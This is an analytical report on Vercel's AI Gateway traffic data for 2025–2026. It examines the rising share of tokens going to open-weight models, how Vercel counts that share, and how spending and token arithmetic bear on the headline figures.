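# Vercel's AI Gateway data and the shift to open-weight models

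## Open-weight models, tokens and AI gateways

The American software company Vercel runs AI Gateway, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of AI models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled 7% of its traffic in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). On 19 October, heise online (2026) reported the first figure above 70%. Spending shifted much less. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) put the open-weight share of estimated spending in August at 14%. These figures cover only one service, and *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (Constellation Research, 2026) warns against treating them as market share.

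### What downloading the weights allows

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that applies them to text. During training, the lab that makes the model runs enormous amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make it better at predicting what comes next. Anyone who has the weights and the program can then run the model, even if the lab keeps the training text private.

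An open-weight model is one whose lab publishes the weights for download. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on the servers of the lab or its licensed partners, and customers send text in and get text back. A lab can offer both kinds. Google, for example, sells access to its closed Gemini models and gives away the weights of a smaller family, Gemma.

A downloaded copy of an open-weight model keeps working whatever the lab does next, and nobody can disable it remotely, though a government can forbid its use. Customers of closed models can lose access, as happened in June 2026, when a US export-control directive covered Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Anthropic suspended access to comply, and Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that the model stayed offline until 1 July.

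The holder can also alter the model, usually by training it a little further on their own data, which developers call fine-tuning. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, is one example. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reports that the cost of AI models had cut Harvey's gross margin from about 50% to minus 50% by June, and that the margin turned positive after the company built its own model on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Hugging Face, a site where labs and hobbyists post weights, counted more than 151,000 models derived from the Qwen family alone, according to Constellation Research.

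Anyone who has the weights can also sell access to the model, competing with the lab that paid to train it. The licence determines what they may do with the model. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use, including commercial use, while other labs attach conditions.

Six families of open-weight models, all from Chinese labs, appear repeatedly in the traffic data: DeepSeek and MiniMax (which share their labs' names), Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, StepFun's Step and Alibaba's Qwen.

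### Why open-weight is weaker than open source

People often use "open-source" and "open-weight" interchangeably. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, the first of its monthly reports, referred to "OSS" (open-source software) models, but by July the company had switched to "open-weight", the more accurate term.

Open-source software comes with its source code, so programmers can see how it works and rebuild it with changes. The nearest equivalent for a model is its training code and data, which produced the weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, therefore requires open-source AI to come with its weights, its code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

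Hardly any prominent lab supplies the data recipe the definition asks for. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that included it. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had no motive to understate the field's openness. Fuller release is possible, since Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released the weights, the data and the training code.

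Someone with only the weights can test and change how the model behaves, but cannot look up what the lab trained it on or left out. The Open Source Initiative writes in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that "upstream development decisions become the defaults downstream", and that users may be unable to audit or secure the system fully. A permissive licence does not change this. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, but that alone does not make them open-source AI.

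### Most users rent

The freedom to run a model is of little use without the hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion, according to Tunguz (2026). If each of K3's parameters takes one byte, the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes of fast memory, far more than any single graphics processor holds. The owner also has to keep the hardware busy to justify its cost. Smaller open-weight models fit on modest equipment but are less capable. On the index Mozilla used, the best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the top score, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor scored twenty-three points below it.

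In a survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% cited high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, 24% cited ongoing maintenance, and 23% cited the complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling.

So most of them rent access, either from the lab that trained the model or from an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own hardware. Together AI and Fireworks are two American inference providers. The German hosting company Hetzner now also sells access through *Open Weight AI Models*, which it promotes as running on servers in Europe. Customers who rent can still use altered models. Fireworks told Constellation Research that more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data.

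For a developer, using an open-weight model is much like using a closed one, because either way they send text over the internet, get text back and are billed for it. The difference is in who can sell access. Only Anthropic and its partners can sell Claude, while a dozen companies may offer the same DeepSeek model and compete on price. The choice of provider also determines whose computers receive the text, so a developer can use a Chinese lab's model without sending anything to China.

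### Tokens, and why agents use so many

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. The sentence "Gateways are unglamorous." might become seven tokens: Gate, ways, are, un, glam, orous and the full stop. Each lab cuts text differently, so the same page has a somewhat different number of tokens on different models.

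Labs and providers charge by the token, usually quoting a price per million, with separate rates for input (everything the model reads) and output (everything it writes). Output costs more because the model has to produce it one token at a time, but can process a long input in one pass. Providers also discount cached input, which is text they have just processed and still hold in memory. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a study of a year's traffic on a rival gateway, reports that, on average, an uncached input token costs customers nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached input token. At those ratios, a 500-token answer costs almost as much as the uncached 2,000-token question that prompted it.

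The proportions are very different with agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as searching files, running a program and using the result to choose the next step. The model keeps no memory between calls, so at each step the software resends the whole history, including the original instructions, the files and every earlier result.

Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history. Over 50 calls the model reads

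50 × 5,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 1,475,000 tokens,

although the full history at the end is only 55,000 tokens long. Over 20 calls the same agent would read 290,000. Two and a half times as many calls therefore mean about five times as many tokens. Neither number of calls is far-fetched, since Constellation Research gives 20 or 50 as what an agent might need for one business process.

The traffic on OpenRouter fits this arithmetic. In October 2026 the average agentic request there carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a request from what the company classes as a human user, and 99% of the agents' tokens were input. (OpenRouter sorts access keys by how they behave, for instance how often they call tools, so a person closely supervising an agent still counts as agentic.)

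Small differences in price per token matter a great deal to a customer who runs agents, because the customer pays the difference at every step. Token shares are also a poor guide to how many people or companies use a model. An average agentic request uses about as many tokens as 24 human ones, and most of those tokens are text the model has already processed. A few customers who move their agents to another model can therefore shift token shares more than thousands of people who switch chatbots.

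### One request through a gateway

An AI gateway gives an application a single connection to many models. For example, suppose a customer asks an online shop's help assistant where a parcel is. The shop's software sends the gateway its access key and a request containing the question, the shop's standing instructions, the order details and the name of a model. The gateway checks the key, finds the inference providers that offer that model, removes any that the shop has excluded, and forwards the request to one of the rest. The provider runs the model and sends the answer back to the shop through the gateway. The gateway also records which model was used and the number of input and output tokens. Vercel bases its reports on totals from records like these, with names removed.

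Routing requests through a gateway adds little delay. In *Was ist ein AI Gateway (LLM Gateway)?*, Aleinikov (2026) measured the delay from two other gateways, Kong and Portkey, at less than two milliseconds each. A gateway also lets customers set rules. In November Vercel (2026) added a filter that excludes providers by the country of their headquarters, and audits meant to detect providers that read customers' prompts for purposes other than answering them.

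Routing means choosing which model handles each request. In the simplest case, the developer writes the model's name into the code. On Vercel's gateway, that name is a short piece of text such as "alibaba/qwen3.6-plus", and to try a model from Anthropic instead, the developer only has to replace that text. Without a gateway, the same change can mean a new account, another key and a separate bill. The developer may also have to rewrite some code, because labs do not all expect requests in the same format. A developer can also route by task, sending simple questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one.

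Switching models takes a one-line change, but Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) goes too far in concluding that "nothing locks a customer in". Instructions polished for one model may work less well on another, and a careful team will test the new model on its own tasks before trusting it with customers. In Mozilla's survey, 18% of developers named the difficulty of evaluating or comparing models as a challenge. Still, the edit takes a minute to make and a minute to undo, so trying another model is easy.

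### Vercel and what it gains from switching

Vercel's main business is hosting developers' websites and applications. It also maintains Next.js, a widely used framework for building them, and a toolkit for adding AI models to them. Vercel sells AI Gateway alongside these products. By mid-2026 the gateway was carrying tens of trillions of tokens a month.

Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three* attributes the appeal of Vercel's gateway to convenience for teams already on the platform, who get one key, one bill and built-in monitoring. That convenience matters more to a company that uses eight models from five labs than to one that can buy all the models it needs directly from a single lab. Vercel therefore works to offer more models. In October, Vercel (2026) announced a partnership that made it one of a limited number of platforms to offer Microsoft's own models.

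The same interest affects the monthly reports, which are marketing as well as data. In the July edition, Vercel found a different leader in text, images and video, and concluded that having the best of each "requires routing across at least three labs". Its figures support that conclusion, which also promotes the routing service it sells. This interest gives Vercel no obvious reason to favour open-weight models over closed ones, since it sells both. Nor do cheap models necessarily benefit a gateway. OpenRouter takes a fee of roughly 5% of what customers spend on tokens, and Sacra points out that inexpensive Chinese models can raise its volume while lowering its revenue per token.

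Bias in who uses the gateway is harder to correct for than any slant in the writing. Vercel's customers are mostly teams that build web software, and those on the gateway have chosen a tool designed to make changing models easy. They may well switch sooner and more often than a bank that has a yearly contract with one lab and sends no tokens through Vercel.

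## How Vercel counts open-weight use

Vercel ends each edition of its monthly report, the AI Gateway Production Index, with a few notes on measurement. Each edition is named for the month it appears and covers data through the previous month, so the newest figures in the August edition are for July.

Volume is the number of tokens the gateway routes. Spend is an estimate because some teams bring their own keys, meaning they use their own account with a lab through the gateway. To treat all teams the same way, Vercel values each request at the lab's list price, before discounts or private contracts. A company that has negotiated 30% off Claude is therefore counted as if it paid full price. Taken literally, the rule also values requests to a DeepSeek model at DeepSeek's own price, even when the customer bought them from a cheaper inference provider.

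The average price per token is total spend divided by total volume. In July spend grew 37% and volume grew 59%, and 1.37 ÷ 1.59 is 0.86, a fall of about 14%. Vercel gives 13.6%, presumably from unrounded figures. The average can fall without any lab cutting prices if customers move to cheaper models, as they did in July. Vercel calculates that the average would have stayed roughly flat if customers had kept June's mix of models.

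The open-weight shares, unlike these three measures, depend on which models Vercel considers open-weight, and the July edition contains two different rules for deciding this.

### Four labs or every open model

The token and spend shares in the July edition cover only four labs: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, all of which serve their own models on the gateway. Vercel sorts this traffic by inference provider. The same edition reports that roughly one in eight enterprise customers was using an open-weight model. For that figure, Vercel sorts by model and counts every open-weight model, regardless of who ran it. The August edition uses the same four-lab rule for its shares.

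Under these rules, a team that uses only Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models counts as an open-weight customer, but none of its tokens count as open-weight. The four-lab rule also misses open-weight models from Google (Gemma), StepFun (Step) and OpenAI (GPT-OSS). It may miss some DeepSeek and Kimi traffic too. If the inference provider Novita runs a DeepSeek model, a count by provider puts those tokens under Novita. Vercel ranked Novita as the gateway's tenth most popular provider in May 2026, so there is some traffic of this kind.

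All these omissions make the open-weight share look smaller than it is. Vercel calls the rule "conservative", which is fair.

The figures in the August edition put a rough upper limit on how much open-weight use the rule can miss. In July, Anthropic had 29.8% of tokens, OpenAI 12.8%, Google 10.7% and the four open-weight labs 36%. That leaves about 11% for everyone else, including xAI, whose Grok models on the gateway are closed. Even if all the remaining tokens had gone to open-weight models, the open-weight share would have been about 47%. Gemma and GPT-OSS could add a little more, since Vercel may include them in Google's and OpenAI's shares.

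### The revised figure for April

The July and August editions both put the open-weight share for April at 11%, as does a Vercel explainer on open-weight models that includes the July data. But Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports the results of the September edition and gives 13% for April. Vercel apparently revised the figure. Because both numbers are rounded, the true change could be little more than one point.

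Vercel warns in the July edition that it may revise earlier months because data may still be incomplete. In the August edition, the reason it gives is that "methodology is updated". Late data seems an unlikely cause of the change in the April figure, which had already stayed the same through two editions. A wider definition of open-weight would raise the figure, but so would a smaller correction, such as assigning one provider's traffic to a different lab.

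Kitson, Vaughan-Nichols and a weekly bulletin from Vercel (2026) all report results from the September edition without stating the counting rule. heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026), a short notice about the October edition, does not mention the rule either. The omission matters because the definition may have changed just as the open-weight share jumped from 36% in July to 56% in August.

If Vercel did widen the rule, and July's 36% still uses the old one, the revision of April's share from 11% to 13% gives some idea of the effect. Adding the same two points to July would account for a tenth of the 20-point jump. Raising July in the same proportion would bring it to about 43% and account for a third. Counting all 11 points that belonged to other labs in July as open-weight would account for a little over half, which is a rough upper limit. That would still leave a rise of about nine points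 in one month, less whatever Gemma and GPT-OSS contribute. If Vercel recalculated July for the September edition and still got 36%, the definition explains none of the jump.

The average price per token allows a check that does not depend on the rule for August. In July the four labs had 36% of volume and 8.6% of spend, which puts their average price at 0.24 times the gateway average and everyone else's at 1.43 times. If open-weight models' share rises to 56% and both prices stay the same, the new average is

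0.56 × 0.24 + 0.44 × 1.43 = 0.76,

a fall of 24%. Kitson reports that the average price actually fell by 23.2% in August. A rise of only ten points would have lowered it by about 12%.

The match is not proof, because other changes also affected the average price. Kitson says that nine in ten teams that had been using Claude Fable 5 cut back on it, and that they most often moved to Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token. Still, the price data make it more likely that most of the jump was real.

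### The live leaderboard

Vercel also publishes a ranking that it updates daily. The guide to this ranking, *AI Gateway Leaderboards*, lists four charts, which cover models, labs, applications and inference providers. For each model and lab, the data show its daily share of requests, tokens and spend since 1 October 2025. Anyone may download and reuse the data.

Vercel's *Access and share AI Gateway leaderboard data* shows that each row gives one model's or lab's share of one measure on one day. For example, Gemini 3 Flash had 23.9% of text tokens on 10 May 2026. A reader who dislikes the four-lab rule can therefore choose a different list of open-weight models and add up their shares. The sum will probably be too low, because the ranking names only the top models. In May the page named nine and put the remaining 21.3% of traffic under "Other".

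Vercel also publishes the leaderboard data only as percentages, without token counts. Analysts therefore can't weight each day by its token volume, which they would need to do to combine daily shares into a monthly one. The monthly index avoids this problem because Vercel calculates each share from the month's total.

In August Constellation Research published three readings from the live data. Open-weight models had 28.4% of tokens on 24 June and 62% on 22 August, and about half over the latest two months. The June reading is close to the monthly index, which has 29% for that month, but "about half" is harder to reconcile with it. The period from 24 June to 22 August contains 7 days of June, 31 of July and 22 of August. If every day had its month's average share, the figure for the whole period would be

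(7 × 29 + 31 × 36 + 22 × 56) ÷ 60 = 42.5%.

Growth in traffic gives the later days more weight. July's volume was 59% higher than June's, and if August grew by the same percentage, the estimated open-weight share would be about 45%. Even if volume doubled in August, the share would be only 47%. So either "about half" rounds up a figure in the mid-forties, or the live chart counted more models as open-weight than the monthly index did.

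### Why the 62% day is weak evidence

Vaughan-Nichols reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced the 62% figure on LinkedIn as a record and wrote that it was "very likely just the start". Constellation Research compared that figure, which was for a Saturday, with 28.4% on a Wednesday.

Office work usually drops at weekends, while personal assistants and scheduled jobs keep running. If closed models do more of the office work, their share will drop on a Saturday even if nobody changes models. Suppose open-weight models process 56 of every 100 tokens on a weekday and closed models process 44. If closed-model traffic falls by 22% on Saturday, to 34 tokens, and open-weight traffic stays the same, the open-weight share rises to 62%. Vercel has not published how much each kind of traffic changes at weekends, and the leaderboard's percentages don't show whether open-weight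 use rose or closed use fell.

A record is also the highest day in a fluctuating series, so it nearly always exceeds the typical level around it. The August average of 56% is a better measure of that month. The October edition's full-month share of more than 70% is much stronger evidence than one Saturday at 62%.

### Tokens are an uneven unit

Even an exact count of tokens does not measure the amount of work done, because labs split text into tokens differently. If two labs processed the same amount of text but one split it into 20% more tokens, that lab would have 55% of the total. A difference of that size could decide which side has a narrow majority, but it could not turn an 11% share into 56%.

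Cached input has a larger effect on what the totals mean, because the gateway counts an agent's history again at every step. Vercel does not specify in the notes to its July and August editions whether it values cached input at the full input price or the discounted one. Databricks, a data-software company that publishes a similar index from its own gateway, specifies that it uses the discounted rate. If Vercel used the full price, its spend estimates would be too high for any model that does a lot of agent work, and so would the average price per token.

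Cloudflare, which runs another gateway, explains that some providers include cached tokens in their input totals and others list them separately. It says its software adjusts for this difference to avoid counting them twice. Vercel may well do the same, but its notes do not cover this.

### How much depends on a few large applications

If one application accounts for 10% of the gateway's tokens and its owner replaces a Gemini model with a DeepSeek one, the open-weight share rises by ten percentage points, perhaps overnight, even if no one else changes anything.

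Vercel's live *AI model leaderboards* provide weak evidence that open-weight use is concentrated in this way. One list ranks models by the percentage of teams that used them between mid-August and mid-November 2026. Jev, a specialised model that returns structured decisions for software to act on, ranked first with 19.0% of teams. The other nine models in the top ten were five Claude models, two OpenAI models and two Gemini models. No DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, MiniMax, Step or Qwen model made the top ten, although only 7.0% of teams used the tenth-placed model. None of them appeared in a second list either, which ranks models by how many teams send them more tokens than they send any other model.

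Open-weight models processed more than half the gateway's tokens in August, so their absence from the top ten suggests that a fairly small number of heavy users sent much of that traffic. Alternatively, many teams might use open-weight models but divide their work among so many that no single model ranks high enough. That seems less likely because token volume was concentrated in July, when DeepSeek V4 Flash alone processed nearly a fifth of all tokens, more than any other model.

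In July, Google's share of the tokens used by personal assistants fell by more than half, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. Google's share of all gateway tokens dropped from 24.0% to 10.7%. One or two popular assistants could have caused these changes by switching their default model, although many small teams may instead have switched models at about the same time.

Vercel's ranking of applications cannot show whether a few large customers account for much of the open-weight use. It includes only applications whose owners have agreed to appear, and it gives their order but not their share of traffic. Poke, an assistant that people use through messaging apps, ranked first in May, but the ranking does not show how many tokens it used or which models it ran. To test for concentration, Vercel would have to publish the share of tokens from its ten largest customers or recalculate the open-weight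 share without them.

### Traffic outside the gateway

The index covers only requests that developers send through the gateway. It leaves out companies that connect to Claude directly, though it would include them if they used their Anthropic keys through Vercel. It also leaves out people who pay for a chat subscription. These two gaps probably exclude more closed-model use than open-weight use. Companies that run models on their own hardware are also missing, and they mostly run open-weight models.

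Large cloud platforms sell both open-weight and closed models. Some of their traffic passes through Vercel, since Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI were among the gateway's ten most popular providers in May, but Vercel's data excludes requests that customers send directly to those platforms. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, suspects that the large clouds run a great deal of open-weight traffic but has not seen them break down their usage by type of model. He calls all the existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

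Vercel's gateway is also small compared with several other services. In mid-2026 it carried tens of trillions of tokens a month. OpenAI's API, which developers use to connect to its models, averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, or roughly 267 trillion for the month, according to the venture capital firm a16z. OpenRouter processed 250 trillion in a single week in November 2026. Fireworks says it handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Constellation Research. At that rate, it would take less than three days to process 100 trillion, the top of Vercel's monthly range.

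Kitson's headline, that open-weight models process a "majority of AI tokens", goes well beyond the data, which cover only Vercel's gateway. The article's first sentence states this limit, and Vercel's bulletin correctly refers to "AI Gateway's tokens".

A rough calculation shows how much the missing traffic could change the open-weight share. If Vercel's gateway handles 100 trillion tokens a month, with 70% going to open-weight models, then adding OpenAI's API traffic at its October 2025 level, all counted as closed, gives a combined open-weight share of 19%. Adding Fireworks' traffic instead, all counted as open-weight, gives 98%. Neither figure is an estimate for the whole market, and nobody can tell from Vercel's data alone which is closer to the actual share.

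## Token traffic from December 2025 to November 2026

Vercel's monthly editions and press coverage of them give the open-weight share of tokens for six of the ten months from December 2025 to September 2026. Figures for individual labs allow an estimate for a seventh, May.

| Month of data | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight tokens per 100 others | Edition and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% | 8 | September edition, Gillin |
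| April 2026 | 11%, later 13% | 12, later 15 | July edition, Vercel; September edition, Kitson |
| May | 23–27% (estimate) | 30–37 | Calculated below |
| June | 29% | 41 | July edition, Vercel |
| July | 36% | 56 | August edition, Vercel |
| August | 56% | 127 | September edition, Kitson |
| September (probably) | over 70% | over 233 | October edition, heise online |

The third column gives the ratio of open-weight traffic to all other traffic on the gateway. It is a better guide to speed than the share, whose growth must eventually slow because it cannot pass 100%. The ratio roughly doubled between December and April, if both figures come from the September edition. It then about tripled by June, rose 38% in July and more than doubled in August. The share rose by at most six percentage points in the four months to April and by at least 43 in the next four.

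September, the month in the last row, is inferred from Vercel's usual schedule, because heise online gave no month for the figure in its 19 October notice. But according to Kitson, the September edition included some readings up to 16 September, so an edition can include data from after the month it mainly covers. August's 56% is therefore the latest figure with a definite month and an exact value. The 70% is more recent but only a minimum.

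### DeepSeek's rise and Google's fall

In April DeepSeek had less than 1% of the gateway's tokens, so nearly all of that month's 11% open-weight share came from the other three labs in Vercel's count, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. DeepSeek then rose to 17% in May, 22.6% in June and about a quarter in July. The other three labs' combined share fell from about 10% in April to about 6% in June. If their May share was between those two figures, the open-weight total for May was between 23% and 27%.

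The spring surge thus came from a single lab's models. In the first edition, published in May, Vercel wrote of open models that "there is no loyalty to specific labs", and traffic over the next two months fitted that description.

Google, by contrast, lost share. It led the gateway in April with 38% of tokens, according to a summary of Vercel's first edition, then dropped to 24.0% in June and 10.7% in July. Vercel describes Google's April volume as a surge that later reversed, so April is a high starting point for measuring the decline.

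Much of this change took place among cheap models built for high volume. Google's Gemini 3 Flash handled nearly a quarter of text tokens on one day in May. By July, DeepSeek V4 Flash handled the most tokens, 70% more than the second-place model. It made up roughly three-quarters of DeepSeek's traffic and handled more tokens than all of Google's models combined.

DeepSeek passed Google in July mainly because Google's share fell 13.3 points, while DeepSeek's rose only about 2.4. Google went from 1.4 points ahead in June to about 14 points behind in July.

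Vercel writes in the August edition that most of the token share Google gave up went to DeepSeek. The sentence is about personal assistants, and it would also be a fair summary of the whole gateway since April, with Google down about 27 points and DeepSeek up about 24. It does not describe the whole gateway in July. DeepSeek's gain that month was less than a fifth of Google's loss. The other three open-weight labs gained more, about 4.6 points between them, and OpenAI gained 2.5. Labs and providers that Vercel does not list separately gained about six. (Shares cannot trace individual requests, so a customer may have left Google for DeepSeek while another left DeepSeek for Moonshot.)

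The State of AI's *Open Source Is Winning the Token War*, which draws on a TechCrunch article from early July, put DeepSeek first, with more than a third of the gateway's tokens. Vercel put it second for July as a whole, behind Anthropic, with a quarter. Both can be right if DeepSeek's share fell during July, even though the monthly series shows a rise that month. For example, a 34% share in the first week and an average of about 22% over the remaining 24 days would give 25% for the month.

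The other open-weight labs regained traffic through two new models. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 reached the gateway on 16 June, and its daily volume grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month. In those two weeks it handled enough traffic to account for 76% of the GLM family's tokens for all of June. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had previously replaced its predecessors faster than any other model Vercel had charted, reached a similar share in its second month.

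Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the Kimi family's volume more than quadrupled over the month. Some of that growth came from larger requests, as the average K3 request carried about twelve times as many tokens as one to its predecessor, K2.5. Vercel calls the demand for K3 "new rather than diverted" because the older Kimi models lost little traffic, but some traffic may still have moved to K3 from Claude, GPT or GLM.

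Some of the 20-point jump in August's open-weight share had already happened by 31 July. K3 was available for only half of July, and its daily volume tripled between its launch week and the last week of the month, so Kimi traffic was already well above its July average when August began.

### A smaller share of a larger total

Closed models lost share in every interval of the series. But the gateway's total volume grew by 29% in June and 59% in July, so traffic to closed models may still have grown.

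July shows this clearly. Set June's total at 100 tokens, of which 29 went to the four open-weight labs and 71 to everyone else. July's total was then 159:

open-weight: 0.36 × 159 = 57 tokens, up from 29;

everyone else: 0.64 × 159 = 102 tokens, up from 71.

Open-weight use nearly doubled. Closed use grew by about 43%, even though its share fell from 71% to 64%.

The same calculation works for each lab. In the table below, June's total is again 100, so each lab's June figure is its percentage share of that month's tokens.

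| Lab | Tokens in June | Share in July | Tokens in July | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32 | 29.8% | 47 | up 48% |
| Google | 24 | 10.7% | 17 | down 29% |
| DeepSeek | 23 | about 25% | 40 | up about 76% |
| OpenAI | 10 | 12.8% | 20 | about doubled |
| MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai | 6 | about 11% | 17 | nearly tripled |
| Everyone else | 5 | about 11% | 17 | more than tripled |

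Anthropic's share fell by two percentage points in July, but it processed almost 50% more tokens than in June. Google was the only lab listed whose traffic fell. The open-weight labs together added traffic equal to about 28% of the gateway's June total. MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai contributed about 11 of those 28 percentage points, so the growth no longer depended on DeepSeek alone.

OpenAI's traffic doubled mostly through growth in its cheapest models. According to Vercel, 85% of the volume OpenAI added in July went to GPT-5 Nano, the cheapest model in the GPT-5 family. Kitson reports that OpenAI's two premium models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, handled 27% of its tokens between 4 and 16 September, while the cheaper Luna and Nano handled more than twice as many. Customers were sending large volumes to cheap closed models as well as open-weight ones, and the open-weight share does not capture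 that.

The 43% is less certain because the last row of the table mixes closed models with the open-weight ones that the four-lab rule leaves out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alone went from 66 tokens to 85, a rise of 28%. Closed use therefore grew substantially in July even if every token in the last row ran on an open-weight model in both months.

Some of this growth probably came from heavier use of agents rather than new customers. Agents accounted for 59% of the gateway's tokens in the first edition's data, and Vercel says that share had doubled in six months.

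For the spring, the calculation needs one extra step because the growth in volume between April and May is known only roughly. In the July edition, Vercel reports that spending in May grew more than twice as fast as volume, and that the average price per token rose by almost 20%. If volume grew by a fraction v, spending grew by more than 2v, and therefore

(1 + 2v) ÷ (1 + v) < 1.2,

which is true only if v is below 0.25. Volume thus grew by less than 25% in May. With June's 29% on top, June's total was between 1.29 and 1.61 times April's.

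Over those two months, open-weight tokens grew by a factor of 3.4 to 4.3, while closed tokens grew by 3% to 29%. Google's share fell 14 points between April and June, mostly because other labs grew. Its own tokens fell by at most 19% and may have risen slightly. The 29% drop in July was different because Google processed less text that month than in June.

### August and the autumn

Closed models' share fell much faster in August, from 64% to 44%. Whether their traffic also fell depends on how much the total grew, and Kitson's account of the August data gives no growth rate for volume. But it is easy to calculate the growth that would have kept closed traffic level:

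64 ÷ 44 = 1.45, or growth of 45%.

If the gateway's token traffic grew by 59% in August, as it did in July, closed models processed about 9% more tokens than the month before. If it grew by 29%, as it did in June, they processed about 11% fewer.

The average price, which fell by 23.2% in August, helps to choose between these. Total spending is volume multiplied by average price, so at the break-even point spending would have changed by a factor of

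1.45 × 0.768 = 1.12.

Traffic to closed models grew in August if spending on the gateway rose by more than about 12%. Spending had risen by 27% in June and 37% in July, so closed-model traffic probably kept growing in August, though more slowly, unless the growth in spending dropped by more than half.

This conclusion would be stronger if Vercel changed its counting rule. If July's open-weight share was 43% under the new rule, which is one of the rough estimates above, closed models started with 57% of July's traffic rather than 64%. Total traffic would then have needed to grow by only 30% to keep closed-model traffic level. That growth could happen with no increase in spending.

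The break-even point for September is about the same. Closed models' share fell from 44% to 30%, so their traffic would have stayed level if total traffic grew by 47%. Without a growth rate or an average price for the month, nobody outside Vercel can tell whether closed-model traffic rose or fell.

Developers on the gateway very likely sent closed models more tokens in September than in April, even though closed models' share of the gateway's tokens fell from 89% to about 30%. For closed-model traffic to stay level, total volume had to almost triple. By July it was already between 2.05 and 2.56 times April's, so growth of between 16% and 45% over August and September combined would have been enough. Volume had grown by 59% in July alone.

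Anthropic's position must have changed, though. It stayed near 30% of tokens in June and July while DeepSeek and Google changed places around it. It could have kept that share in August only if all other closed models had shrunk to 14% of the gateway, compared with about 34% for all other traffic outside the four open-weight labs in July. If all closed models together had less than 30% in September, Anthropic must have had even less. If it kept its July proportion of traffic outside the open-weight labs, about 47%, its share of the gateway would have been about 20% in August and no more than 14% in September.

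It is less clear which open-weight labs gained most in these months, because Kitson does not divide August's 56% among DeepSeek, Moonshot and the others. DeepSeek may have led the August jump, as it led the one in spring, or Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's K3 may have produced much of it. The split would help show what kind of work moved, because DeepSeek's V4 Flash is very cheap and took over much of the personal-assistant traffic, while GLM 5.2 and K3 were built for long agent tasks.

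### The commentary in November

Gillin gives the clearest November statement that developers were shifting rapidly, in an article for the technology news site SiliconANGLE published on 25 November. Gillin calls open-weight models an "overnight sensation" and their rise "breathtaking", citing their increase from 7% of Vercel's tokens in December to 56% in August.

Those figures were nearly three months old when the article appeared. heise online had reported a share above 70% five weeks earlier, so Gillin understated the share the gateway had reached. The choice of period also makes the change look more gradual than it was, because most of the increase came after April. "Breathtaking" is a fair description of traffic on Vercel's gateway.

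The figure is weaker support for the article's larger argument about how enterprises choose AI models. Gillin opens by claiming that the old enterprise strategy of sending every request to one leading closed model "is now collapsing". But consumer products accounted for 43% of the gateway's tokens in June, nearly as much as the 46% from products sold to businesses, and only about one in eight enterprise customers was running an open-weight model. A large rise in the token share could therefore come from consumer assistants even if most enterprises changed nothing. Gillin later writes, more carefully, that "Enterprises aren't abandoning frontier models" but learning to match the model to the problem, which is consistent with the growth in closed traffic through July.

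Lambert, who tracks the use of open models, was more cautious and on 4 November was still asking whether the market for running them is a "rounding error" beside OpenAI and Anthropic. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026), published on 12 November, covers how quickly Vercel's customers replace models of any kind. According to its headline, models have a half-life of six weeks and most traffic runs on models less than two months old.

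This turnover is faster than in the summer. In July, 81% of tokens ran on models added to the gateway in the previous six months, and 19% on older ones. If a model's traffic halves at regular intervals and new models arrive at a steady rate, that 19% implies a half-life of about eleven weeks. The comparison is rough because releases are not steady and Vercel may define half-life differently. Still, a half-life of six weeks would leave only about 5% of traffic on models older than six months.

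Because turnover is high, the September figure rests largely on recently released models and could change again within weeks. GPT-6 Astra joined the gateway on 3 September and accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models two days later. Google had the largest token share of any lab in April and lost nearly three-quarters of it by July. Some turnover happens within a single lab and leaves the open-weight share unchanged, as the move from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5 did in August.

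## Spending on the same gateway

Open-weight models account for a much smaller share of spending on Vercel's gateway than of tokens. The table below compares the two shares by month and includes Anthropic's share of spending. The spending shares come from Vercel up to July and from Kitson for August.

| Month of data | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Relative price (calculated) | Anthropic's share of spending |
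|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 11%, later 13% | under 4% | below 0.34 | 61% |
| May | 23–27% (estimate) | under 4% | below 0.14 | 65% |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | 0.10 | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 0.17 | 65.1% |
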